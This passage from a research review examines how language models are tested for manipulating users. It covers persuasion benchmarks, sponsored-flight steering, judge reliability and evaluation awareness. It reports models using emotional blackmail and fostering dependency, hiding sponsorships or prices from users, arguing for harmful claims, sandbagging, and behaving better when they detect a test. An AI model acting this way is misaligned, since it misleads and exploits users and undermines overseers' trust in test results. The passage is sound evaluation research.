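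The result may also depend on which model plays the user. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 debates about the causes of climate change between GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in every pairing, including self-pairings. One side, the persuader, had a position to argue and, in half the debates, an extra instruction to manipulate. Over 20 rounds, two copies of Luna moved 1.26 points closer together on a seven-point scale, mostly because the persuader gave way, while the mixed pairs moved 0.70 to 0.83 points further apart. The instruction to manipulate had no consistent effect across pairings. The study measured opinions and did not count cues, so it doesn't contradict DeepMind's ranking, but the results of a graded experiment with only one simulated user could be specific to that pairing.

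Simulated rates poorly predict the rates with real users. For non-explicit steering, the simulations found a cue in more than one reply in five, while the human study found one in about one reply in eleven. A constant correction would not fix this, because the simulated rate was higher by 34 percentage points in one condition and 14 in the other, and the ratios also differed.

A modest number of real conversations would largely solve this problem. Estimating a rate near 8.8% to within two percentage points requires about 770 independent replies, or 155 conversations of five replies each, and more if cues cluster within conversations. Researchers could collect that many from people using one or two ethically acceptable prompts, then use simulated users to test variations of those prompts.

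## System prompts that give the model a goal, an incentive or pressure

Under non-explicit steering, Gemini 3 Pro had only a covert goal. Real operators may also use the system prompt to offer the model a benefit for succeeding, set a deadline, describe the user's weak points or name a sponsor, all without mentioning manipulation. Researchers have varied these additions one at a time, mostly with simulated users, and some affect measured manipulation far more than others.

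### A benefit or pressure on top of a goal

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersuSafety, a test framework in which one language model tries to persuade another, OpenAI's GPT-4o, over up to 15 turns. The persuader has a goal and knows facts that the target does not. In one task, it has to sell a retirement plan and knows that the projected returns are inflated. The framework has 472 tasks with harmful goals like this one and 100 with "ethically neutral" goals. The neutral tasks are closer to ordinary commercial use, and a harmful goal can't explain any manipulation in them.

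An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then scored each conversation for 15 unethical strategies, including guilt-tripping, false scarcity and deceptive information. A strategy scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if the judge was unsure and 2 if it was clearly present.

To test incentives, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o play the persuader in the neutral tasks. They either left the task unchanged, offered the persuader a benefit for succeeding, or added pressure such as a time limit or a penalty for poor performance. The table shows the average strategy score for four kinds of target.

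| Addition | Emotionally sensitive | Conflict-averse | Gullible | Anxious | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Benefit | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Pressure | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Pressure increased unethical behaviour for three of the four kinds of target, although Liu and colleagues conclude that it does so "consistently". Most of the rise in the average comes from the conflict-averse targets. The effect is also small. If each score is an average over all 15 strategies, pressure added about 0.7 points to a total out of 30, less than one clearly used tactic per conversation, and the benefit added about 0.1 points. These results come from one 2024 model and have no confidence intervals, so the effect of pressure is plausible but unproven, and there is hardly any sign of an effect from the benefit.

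### Telling the model about the user's weaknesses

Information about the target made a bigger difference. In one condition the persuader knew nothing about the target's personality, and in the other its prompt described it. On neutral tasks, the description raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for manipulative emotional appeals from 1.29 to 1.77 and its score for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28. The score of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B for emotional appeals rose from 0.47 to 1.07. (These are some of the strategies that rose most, so they aren't directly comparable with the averages in the table.)

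The models also adapted their tactics to the target. In the harmful tasks, GPT-4o scored 1.80 for emotional appeals when told that the target was emotionally sensitive and 1.12 when told that the target was resilient.

The persuader's prompt listed persuasion strategies with definitions and instructed the model to choose among them according to the target's "weaknesses and vulnerabilities". Because the model received both information about the target's weaknesses and an instruction to use it, this condition is close to explicit steering. It is therefore weak evidence that a model which learns of a weakness will exploit it unasked. The published template does not show which strategies were listed, so the prompt may have named the same 15 that the judge scored.

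A prompt that describes the target but doesn't tell the model to exploit the description would separate the two effects. It would also be more realistic, since a company's chatbot may well have a customer's history in its prompt with no instructions on how to use it.

### Refusing a task and behaving well in it

Human annotators checked whether each of eight models refused the harmful tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most of them, while the small open model Mistral 7B accepted most. Commercial models generally refused more often than open ones, but Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, refused more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

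In the tasks it did accept, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used unethical strategies heavily. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a gap in its safety training, which apparently taught it to refuse harmful tasks but not to behave ethically in the tasks it accepts.

The models' strategy scores are not directly comparable, because each covers only the tasks that the model accepted. Claude's score rests on a smaller and probably unusual set of tasks. How often users encounter manipulation also depends on how often the model accepts tasks. If a model accepts a share $a$ of tasks and manipulates in a share $m$ of those, the overall rate is $am$. A model that accepts 20% of harmful tasks and manipulates in 90% of those has an overall rate of 18%, while one that accepts 90% and manipulates in 60% of those has an overall rate of 54%, despite manipulating less often in the tasks it accepts.

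Models rarely refuse an ordinary commercial goal because nothing about it is obviously objectionable. The risk to an operator's customers then depends mostly on how often the model manipulates in the tasks it accepts, so a good refusal record offers them little reassurance.

The judge's reliability is hard to assess. Annotators confirmed 92.6% of its scores, but they could already see those scores, which tends to produce more agreement than scoring from scratch. The judge was also instructed to avoid missing any unethical strategy, without an equal warning about false alarms. The judge model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored its own conversations as well as those of the other models.

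### An objective in every scenario

*CogManip* covers newer models and varies the objective itself. It has 1,000 scenarios, 200 in each of five categories: emotional support, decisions where the rules are unclear, civic questions, consumer advice and life planning. Thirteen models each held a four-turn conversation in every scenario, with GPT-4o simulating the user. Another instance of GPT-4o scored each dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of the 15 strategies, for a maximum of 150. Four models averaged more than 30: DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.6. The other nine, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, scored significantly lower.

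The researchers then generated 4,000 more dialogues with DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 under two further kinds of prompt. "Benign guidance" told the assistant to put objective, complete information and the user's autonomy first, and to avoid implicit steering. "Negative pressure" told it to put a particular outcome first, such as steering the user to one option, prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent. For DeepSeek-V3.2, these strategy scores changed as follows from the baseline:

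| Strategy | Negative pressure | Benign guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency (making the user rely on the assistant) | +0.70 | −1.41 |
| Emotional blackmail | +0.36 | −1.03 |
| Fabrication | −0.47 | −0.60 |
| Faking authority | −0.23 | −0.43 |
| Feint and bait (a small concession that lowers the user's guard) | −0.23 | −0.39 |

Benign guidance lowered the scores for dependency and emotional blackmail by two to three times as much as pressure raised them. The baseline prompt probably explains why. It introduced the model as "a dialogue-guiding AI", gave it a "hidden KPI" (a performance target), told it never to mention the target, and listed the user's vulnerabilities. Before each reply, the model had to write down which approach it would use to reach the target.

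The baseline prompt therefore already gave the model a hidden goal and information about the user's weaknesses. The paper does not print the individual targets, so it is hard to judge how strongly they pushed the model towards steering the user. The "pressure" condition added another goal to this prompt, so the rise of 0.70 probably understates the difference between having a goal and having none. Similarly, the ranking of the 13 models shows how they pursue a hidden target but gives little evidence of how they treat a user when they have no target.

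The researchers suggest that the fall in fabrication under both prompts reflects a "spontaneous manipulation tendency without explicit prompting", but the baseline prompt does not fit the description "without explicit prompting". A simpler, untested explanation is that the new objectives made invented facts less useful, since a model can keep someone talking, or make them feel that they need it, without making up a statistic.

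Some of the pressure prompts asked for greater user dependence, so the rise in dependency scores partly reflects the model following instructions. The smaller rise in emotional blackmail is better evidence of a model choosing a manipulative tactic for itself, since none of the objectives the researchers describe called for it.

Benign guidance also raised some scores, including those for "tactical deception" and "strategic sandbagging". The scoring rules define both as cases where a model's written reasoning contains a goal but the model claims in its reply to be neutral or on the user's side. If the researchers added the guidance to a prompt that still contained the hidden target, a model that followed both instructions would produce this pattern. Telling a model to be neutral without removing its target may therefore make its attempts to steer the user harder to notice. The scores can't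 confirm this, because the judge could give similar scores to a model that mentioned the target in its reasoning and then ignored it.

GPT-5.4 reacted much less. Its score for user resistance barely moved under either prompt. This score, from 0 to 1, is the judge's estimate of how far the simulated user kept their own judgement, so it measures efficacy rather than propensity. GPT-5.4's scores for the most overt strategies also stayed the same, which is stronger evidence that it is steady, although some of its other scores fluctuated.

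### GPT-4o as both user and judge

The simulated user's script also weakens the resistance score. The prompt told GPT-4o to waver 30% to 60% of the time whenever the assistant touched on one of the simulated user's weaknesses, so an assistant that targets weaknesses will lower resistance more or less by construction. In addition, the judge scored manipulation and resistance in the same pass. The paper reports a correlation of −0.89 between the two, but the scripted user and shared judge could produce much of it, so it is weaker evidence that manipulation works than it appears.

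The judge's instructions encouraged high scores. The judge was told to identify as many strategies as possible in each turn and "Do not give 0 lightly!" Even a single extra empathetic sentence could count as manipulation. These instructions inflate every score but affect comparisons between prompts less, provided that the judge is equally inclined to score high under each.

The judge also read the reasoning that the model wrote before each reply. This is defensible because some definitions of manipulation require intent, and a written plan to exploit a user's loneliness is about the most direct evidence of intent there is. But the prompt required a written strategy, and a model that plans openly will score higher than one that sends the user an identical reply after a vaguer plan. GPT-5.4 wrote the shortest reasoning of all 13 models, which may have lowered its score. Length can't explain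 the whole ranking, however, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longest reasoning and still ranked outside the top four.

In the study's defence, the researchers compared the judge's scores with human scores. Fourteen trained annotators scored 1,680 dialogues from six of the models, with two annotators for each dialogue. After the researchers put each annotator's scores on a common scale, the correlation with the judge's scores was 0.459. They call this strong evidence of consistency and cite a very small p-value. But with so many dialogues, even a correlation of 0.1 would be statistically significant. A correlation of 0.459 means the two sets of scores share about 21% of their variance.

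The check also leaves the main worries untouched:

- Rescaling removes any disagreement about the overall level of manipulation. The judge's totals fell mostly between 20 and 40, while some annotators used the range from 0 to 120, so nobody can say what a score of 30 means in human terms.
- The annotators worked within the same framework as the judge, stated reasoning included. Their scores can't show how manipulative the replies would look to a user, who sees only the replies.
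- Scoring dialogues says nothing about whether GPT-4o behaves like a real user.

The annotation supports the view that the judge's ranking of dialogues partly agrees with people's. A fall of 1.41 in dependency, averaged over 1,000 dialogues, is probably real, at least in direction. A change of 0.23 is much less certain, since a slight shift in how the judge treats one kind of prompt could produce it.

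### Sponsors in the system prompt

Advertising provides a simpler test, because the operator's interest and the user's are easy to tell apart. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models the job of travel assistant on a flight-booking site. In the system prompt, they named three sponsoring airlines and asked the model to favour them. One version was an instruction to "prioritize displaying" their flights, another was an instruction to guide customers towards buying them, and a third was a statement that company guidelines recommended them. The model then had to suggest one of two similar flights, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one at $500 to $699.

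Eighteen of the 23 models suggested the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 70% for Qwen3 Next, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. The wording of the sponsorship instruction made no significant difference. Models suggested the expensive flight more often to customers with prestigious jobs, such as neurosurgeons (64.1%), than to customers such as warehouse workers (48.6%).

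Wu and colleagues also varied the size of the incentive, telling the model that the site would earn a commission of 1%, 10% or 20%. Most models responded more consistently to the customer's wealth than to the commission. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) ran a replication in *Just Ask for a Table* on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, with 100 trials for each combination of commission and wealth. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the sponsored rate by between −5 and +4 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased the rate by about 80 points.

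This fits the PersuSafety result, where a benefit for the persuader hardly mattered. In both studies, an instruction about what to do had already changed the model's behaviour, and information about what someone stood to gain added little. For the models tested so far, a plain instruction to put sponsors first looks more dangerous than a large commission. This may not hold for newer models that reason more about their principal's interests.

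These rates have no control condition, since Wu and colleagues report no results for models without a sponsorship instruction. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference from such a baseline. For a product $x$, with the same user and the same context,

$$\text{influence}=P(x\mid\text{sponsorship})-P(x\mid\text{no sponsorship})$$

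In the flight test, the second term is probably close to zero, because few advisers would choose the more expensive of two similar flights for no reason. The 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast would then be due almost entirely to influence.

The missing baseline matters more in another experiment. The system prompt asked the model to promote two payday lenders when it believed this was "necessary for the user's benefit". A user then said, for instance, that their rent was due and they were a few hundred dollars short. Claude Opus 4.5 promoted the lenders in 0% to 1% of replies, and the nine other models did so in at least 60%. Some of those models might have mentioned payday loans without a sponsor, perhaps in a list of options with a warning.

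Maier and colleagues found even higher rates, counting promotions in 958 of 1,000 replies from ten open models and in all 200 from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. But they counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan" as a promotion, even if it warned against payday loans. They inspected 30 replies and put the overcount below 2%. That sample is too small to support the figure, because even finding no errors in 30 replies would be compatible with an error rate of about 10%.

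Random assignment offers another way to get a baseline. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 people choose a book with the help of a search engine or a chatbot. If sponsorship had no influence, people would pick sponsored books about a fifth of the time.

### When a sponsored recommendation is manipulation

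A recommendation can favour the sponsor without being manipulative. Suppose a chatbot recommends a $1,300 flight but discloses that the airline is a sponsor and that another flight costs $600. The advice is biased, but the user has every fact needed to reject it. It becomes manipulation when the model weakens the user's ability to judge, for example by leaving out the cheaper price, praising the sponsored flight without grounds or presenting a paid suggestion as impartial. Qiu and Mei similarly write that users cannot discount what they cannot perceive.

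By this standard, the rates in the first flight test measure bias but can't show manipulation, because they record only which flight the model chose. In half of the set-up, the prompt told the model to add nothing to its suggestion, which ruled out any disclosure.

A second flight test comes closer to measuring manipulation. The user had already asked to book with an unsponsored airline, and Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model brought up the sponsored flight anyway, and how. The table shows results for less well-off customers when the models reasoned before replying. The last column is the first multiplied by the fourth.

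| Model | Raised the sponsored flight | Described it more favourably, if raised | Left out the price, if raised | Did not disclose the sponsorship, if raised | Raised it without disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 93% | 0% | 38% | 38% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 18% | 0% | 84% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 24% | 0% | 82% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 3% | 0% | 74% | 49% |
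| Qwen3 Next | 55% | 55% | 29% | 61% | 34% |

The models' ranking depends on which behaviour one counts. Grok 4.1 Fast pushed the sponsored flight hardest but was fairly open about the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 usually described the two flights even-handedly but rarely said that one of the airlines was paying. The contrast was sharpest in Claude Opus 4.5, which almost never favoured the sponsored flight in its wording but failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time when it raised that flight. No model was found to make a false statement about the flights.

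Leaving out the price is the clearest manipulation in the table, because price was the main difference between the flights. One-sided praise is also manipulative if it misrepresents the flight. Wu and colleagues randomised which airlines were sponsors, so an honest adviser would have had reason to prefer the sponsored flight at most half the time, even ignoring price. On that reasoning, Grok's 93% must include a good deal of unsupported praise.

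Silence about sponsorship is difficult to classify as manipulation. Wu and colleagues treat it as potentially deceptive, citing the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation and US consumer law. In Grice's account, cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs. Under consumer law, the Federal Trade Commission has acted against rankings that looked objective but depended on payment. Such silence clearly counts as manipulation if manipulation is defined as hidden influence. Under El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, it counts if the user takes the advice to be impartial and the omission is likely to mislead them. A count of the eight cues used by Akbulut and colleagues would miss it, since none of them covers an undisclosed interest.

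The model also cannot hide a sponsorship that it has no information about. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for advertisements in the results that AI agents receive from outside tools, such as shopping services. Ads were rare, but only 9.3% of the 6,499 they found were explicitly labelled as sponsored. An agent that unknowingly passes on an unlabelled ad gives biased advice without concealing the sponsorship, and whoever ran the tool is responsible. A model that recommends a payday loan and clearly states the interest rate may be doing serious harm, but it is manipulating the user only if it also plays on their desperation.

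It is unclear how far these findings apply to current products. According to Qiu and Mei, the major AI assistants with paid advertising kept labelled ads visibly separate from the generated answer as of May 2026, and OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. The system prompts in the flight tests are more like what a travel company might write for its own assistant.

### Instructions from the operator and requests from the user

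An operator can try to protect users by telling the model in the system prompt to act only in the customer's best interests. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence saying this, many models recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini generally recommended it more, often over 90% of the time. Maier and colleagues tried the same sentence on GPT-4o, and its rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 45% to 26%, the best result they got from any system-prompt change. If each figure is based on 100 trials, as in the rest of their study, the 95% interval for the fall is roughly 6 to 32 percentage points.

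To test what users could do for themselves, they then kept the sponsorship instruction and added one request of at most thirty tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| Request added to the user's message | Ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
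| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The most effective request in *Just Ask for a Table* asked for a table and also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That price instruction alone reduced the rate for the open models to 2.4%, so the table accounts for at most a further 1.4 points, despite the study's title. The table may have done more for GPT-4o, whose rate was 13% with the price instruction alone and 0% with both. Nobody tested a request for a table that left the choice of criterion to the model, which would be a more useful experiment for users who care about comfort or a short layover as well as price.

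Maier and colleagues compared a thirty-token user request, which contained an exact rule for choosing, with one sentence about the customer's interests added to the system prompt. The added sentence contained no criterion and appeared alongside an instruction to favour sponsors. The comparison therefore doesn't support their conclusion that a user with such a short request can outperform an operator who rewrites the whole system prompt. An operator could put the same rule in the system prompt or delete the instruction about sponsors.

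The large fall appears reliable. Across the ten open models, 465 of 1,000 paired trials switched from the sponsored flight to another answer when the user asked for the table, and 6 switched the other way. The starting rate is less certain because it depends on the judge. For the same replies, it was 47% with GPT-4o as the judge, 65% with an open model and 71% with GPT-4o mini. The rates after each request differed by less than five points between judges, since a reply that plainly picks the cheapest flight leaves little to interpret.

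The replication also provides evidence on whether a judge should read a model's reasoning. In an early version, the judge saw reasoning that repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt and counted this as disclosure to the user. The measured rate of sponsorship concealment was therefore only 3%, which Maier and colleagues say was too low by an order of magnitude. In *CogManip*, by contrast, access to the reasoning probably raised manipulation scores.

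## Direct requests to argue for harmful claims, and the effect of test settings

The sponsorship prompts gave models an ordinary commercial goal and left open how to pursue it. In other tests, the model is directly told to persuade someone to adopt a belief or take an action, including some that are plainly abhorrent. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) built one such test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), in *It's the Thought that Counts*. It measures how often a model tries to persuade when told to, whether or not anyone is convinced.

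### How the Attempt to Persuade Eval works

APE has 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories:

- Benign facts, such as that the earth orbits the sun.
- Benign opinions, such as that pizza is the best food.
- Controversial claims, in 50 pairs of opposites (for example, on when life begins).
- Conspiracy theories.
- Claims that would undermine human control of AI.
- "Non-controversially harmful" claims, which urge the user to commit serious violence or abuse. These are called "clearly harmful" below.

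An OpenAI model wrote most of the claims. Ordinary models tend to refuse to write the clearly harmful ones, so the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed by further training.

Each conversation then goes like this:

1. GPT-4o plays a user whose belief in the claim is between 0 and 20 out of 100, and writes a message disagreeing with it.
2. The tested model gets a system prompt that describes a research study on persuasion, gives it the goal of persuading users of the claim, and tells it to persuade "as if your life depends on it".
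3. The two models exchange messages for three rounds.
4. A judge, also GPT-4o, marks whether each reply tried to persuade. A second judge marks explicit refusals. A reply can also be neither, for instance if the model discusses the topic without arguing for the claim.

The main results use only the first reply. The researchers chose three rounds because attempts become less frequent as a conversation goes on and drifts from the topic.

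Three researchers labelled a sample of replies to check the judge, which agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on clearly harmful topics. The sample left out explicit refusals, which are easy to code, and included extra non-attempts, which are rare, so agreement on ordinary replies is probably higher. To test whether the judge could also score the intensity of persuasion, the researchers told GPT-4o to persuade at a set level and had the judge estimate it. The judge was right 86% of the time with two levels, 58% with three and 2% with a hundred, so they kept the two-level code.

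### Attempts and manipulation

In this test, an attempt is any content "with the apparent goal of shaping, reinforcing, or changing" someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions. This includes good arguments as well as manipulation through guilt.

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, show how much ordinary conversation fits this definition. They removed the instruction to persuade from the APE prompt and tested a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B. The judge still found attempts to persuade for 91% of benign facts, 78% of controversial claims and 23% of conspiracy theories, though for none of the clearly harmful claims. The 91% presumably consists mostly of the model correcting a user who had denied a fact. The 78% can't reflect a consistent political leaning, because with 78 attempts across 50 pairs of opposite claims, the model must have argued for both sides in at least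 28 pairs. Most likely it was offering counterarguments to whatever the user had said.

Attempts on harmful topics probably involve manipulation more often, since there are few sound reasons for believing a false conspiracy theory. In one published conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for a theory about aircraft by mixing real government secrets with false claims about vapour trails. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition would count the false claims as manipulation. But APE does not record tactics, so its attempt rates don't show how often models manipulate.

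It also measures what models do when instructed, so the problems of interpretation discussed at the start apply. It is most useful for judging whether someone could get propaganda or recruitment messages from a model just by asking.

### Results from 2025

Every model in the 2025 paper argued for the benign claims, but they differed widely on the clearly harmful ones. GPT-4o attempted persuasion for 59 of the 100 harmful claims, and Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for around 30. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused almost all of them.

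Inspect Evals' *APE*, a version of the test in a public collection, includes a replication from March 2026 on three of these older models. It found the following attempt rates in the first reply:

| Model | Controversial | Conspiracy | Undermining human control | Clearly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99% | 100% | 98% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 79% | 93% | 3% |
| o4-mini | 61% | 13% | 20% | 0% |

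Rates vary so much by topic that an average over all six categories is not very informative. If the benign categories are at 100%, GPT-4.1 averages about 85% and o4-mini about 49%, although both argued for few or none of the clearly harmful claims. *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, a small student project by Begmuratov, found that four open-weight models, like the commercial models, had high rates for conspiracy theories, ranging from 85% to 100%.

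Kowal and colleagues also compared persuasion with direct help. They reworded the harmful claims as requests for help ("Can you help me..."), and GPT-4o refused all 100. They conclude that its safeguards covered harmful acts but not persuading other people to commit them. However, the instruction to persuade came from the system prompt, while the request for help came from the user. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt more weight, so this difference may explain part of the gap. A fairer test would put both instructions in the system prompt or both in the user message.

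### The 2026 rerun and newer models

In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues published results for newer models. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion on almost none of the clearly harmful topics. They also refused 15% to 20% of requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 had hardly ever refused these. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those on the clearly harmful topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35% of requests on those topics.

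The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that a developer can bring the rate on extreme topics close to zero in a highly capable model, so Gemini 3 Pro's greater capability did not make its rate unavoidable.

There appear to be no published APE results for later models. The closest evidence is in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026), which reports nine other persuasion tests on fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the model had to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false answer to a factual question, using a named strategy such as an appeal to authority. Claude Fable 5.1 declined in 84% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Counting only explicit refusals would miss these corrections. Under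 APE, such a reply would probably count as neither an attempt nor a refusal.

When GPT-5.6 Sol did argue for the false answer, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. Its low overall score on this test therefore reflected unwillingness rather than a lack of skill.

Claude Fable 5.1 also refused every round of a game in which it had to get another model to say a codeword without that model noticing. The codewords need not be harmful, so the model was apparently refusing because of the covert method rather than the topic. APE can't tell these two reasons for refusal apart, because its prompts on harmless topics include an instruction to persuade but none to deceive.

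A model's willingness to manipulate on one test is a poor guide to its willingness on another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) ranked six models by how much they manipulated in five settings, including a negotiation, a sales conversation and a debate. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. Six models are too few to measure any single correlation well, and the debate score measured how far the jurors' beliefs moved, which is efficacy rather than propensity. But Dementaviciute and colleagues tested fifteen models and found a similar average correlation, 0.03, between their three reliable tests of manipulation. A good APE result is therefore poor evidence of how a model will behave in another setting, such as a sales conversation.

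### What changed the attempt rate

The two APE studies varied several test settings. The table shows the effect of each change on the attempt rate for clearly harmful topics.

| Change | Tested model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing two sentences of framing | Gemini 3 Pro | Almost all | 75% |
| Raising reasoning effort from low to high | Gemini 3 Pro | About 90% | About 25% |
| Raising reasoning effort from low to high | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 | About 0% | About 0% |
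| Having Gemini 2.5 Pro play the user instead of GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 64% | 71% |
| Removing safeguards by further training | GPT-4o | 69% | 98% |
| Moving to a newer release | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | 35% | Almost all |

GPT-4o's main result in the 2025 paper was 59%, but it starts at 64% in one row and 69% in another. All three figures come from the same basic design, so a difference of five or ten points between two models may mean little.

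**Reasoning effort**, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, had the largest effect of any setting that an ordinary customer can change. The rerun's main finding, that Gemini worsened, appears to come from the low setting and may not hold at high effort. At low effort, Gemini 3 Pro was much more willing to argue for harmful claims than Gemini 2.5 Pro. At high effort, its rate was about 25%, below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35%.

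More reasoning may give a model more chance to notice that it should refuse, but nobody has tested that explanation here. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 already made almost no attempts to argue for harmful claims, so their results can't show whether reasoning would reduce a high rate in other models.

Kowal and colleagues removed the sentence "This is a research study on persuasion" and the one about the model's life depending on it. The first may suggest that nobody will come to harm, and the second adds pressure. The published example of the shorter prompt also lacks the phrase "very effectively". The fall to 75% therefore followed at least two changes, and it is unclear which of them mattered. The model still argued for three quarters of the most harmful claims when given a plain instruction, so the framing was not the main cause of its compliance.

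This fits the 2025 paper's conclusion that mild changes to the prompt have little effect, but the evidence for that conclusion is narrow. The researchers replaced the sentence about a research study with one of five roles: an online debater, a chatbot in a peer support forum, a virtual influencer, a guide to controversial topics or a political strategist. Attempt rates stayed fairly stable. However, the researchers tested only GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B, and every version of the prompt kept the instruction to persuade. The role descriptions also called for influence, and the guide's mentioned "subtly guiding" users through selective framing. The experiment therefore shows that a model told to persuade will do so in these roles, but not how it would behave in them without that instruction.

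Zaman and colleagues tested five framings, ranging from a ban on manipulation to explicit permission. In a game about sharing a common pool of money, framing affected behaviour more than incentives or task difficulty did. In the debate, where every version of the prompt assigned the model the false side, framing had almost no effect on the outcome. Describing the model's role or what is permitted may have little effect once the prompt has told the model what to argue.

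Attempt rates varied between releases of the same model family. Kowal and colleagues tested the March, May and June 2025 versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the May version had a very high attempt rate on extreme topics. After they reported this to Google, the June version had rates around 50 percentage points lower for claims about physical violence and child sexual abuse. Rates rose again in Gemini 3 Pro but were much lower in the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. *APE eval*, the student project's web page, describes a preliminary analysis showing a similar jump between two versions of DeepSeek's V3 model.

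Two versions sold under the same name can differ by 50 points, so a published rate applies only to the exact version tested. This complicates safety policies like Google DeepMind's, which ties new assessments to gains in capability, because the Gemini results suggest that willingness can change a lot between releases only months apart.

The choice of judge and simulated user affects the measured attempt rate. Five judges read the same GPT-4o replies and put its attempt rate between 56% and 65%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the simulated user, the range was 57% to 74%, and GPT-4o refused 19% of the time instead of 28%. These effects are modest compared with those of reasoning effort or release, but large enough to reorder models with similar rates.

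Further training can also change how often a model tries to persuade without being asked. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on truthful arguments about harmless topics, then ran their version of APE without the persuasion instruction. Persuasion attempts rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from 0% to 4% on clearly harmful claims. Training a model to write better sales copy could therefore make it more likely to argue for falsehoods, at least if larger models behave the same way.

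### How much wording can matter

APE tried few wordings, but researchers have varied the wording systematically for a related behaviour, sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to go along with what a user says even when the user is wrong. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) tested it with multiple-choice questions in six African languages. After a model had answered correctly, a follow-up message named a wrong option, either as a possibility ("Candidate answer") or as a fact ("Correct answer"). The study measured how much more often the model switched to the wrong option when the message presented it as fact.

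The researchers made this comparison with three sets of wording. The assertive version increased switching by 42.5 percentage points with one set, 28.5 with another and 20.1 with the third. The average increase was 30.4 points, with a 95% interval of 28.4 to 32.3. That interval includes only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Including the uncertainty from the choice of wording widened it to 20.7 to 42.0 points.

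One paraphrase had an even larger effect. In Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, Qwen3 8B chose the wrong option in 34 of 48 cases with the original follow-up and in 2 of 48 with the paraphrase.

An apparently neutral instruction to independently verify the answer also reduced switching by 17.4 points on average, but it roughly doubled the effect of the assertive wording, from 20.5 points to 40.2. A researcher who added such a line to every prompt as a precaution would get a different estimate of that effect.

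These were small open models, and agreeing with a user differs from trying to influence one, so the figures don't transfer to manipulation, but the statistical point does. The usual interval around an attempt rate covers variation between topics, and it will be too narrow if other reasonable wordings of the prompt give different rates. Testing three or four wordings and reporting the spread would fix this at little cost, since Inspect Evals' run of three models on all 600 claims, with one reply each, cost about $16.

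### When a model recognises a test

Models can often tell a test from real use, and if they behave better when they notice one, tests will understate how often they misbehave. The evidence on whether they do is mixed:

- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which changing a model's internal representation of being tested altered its safety-related behaviour. The size and direction of the change varied between models.
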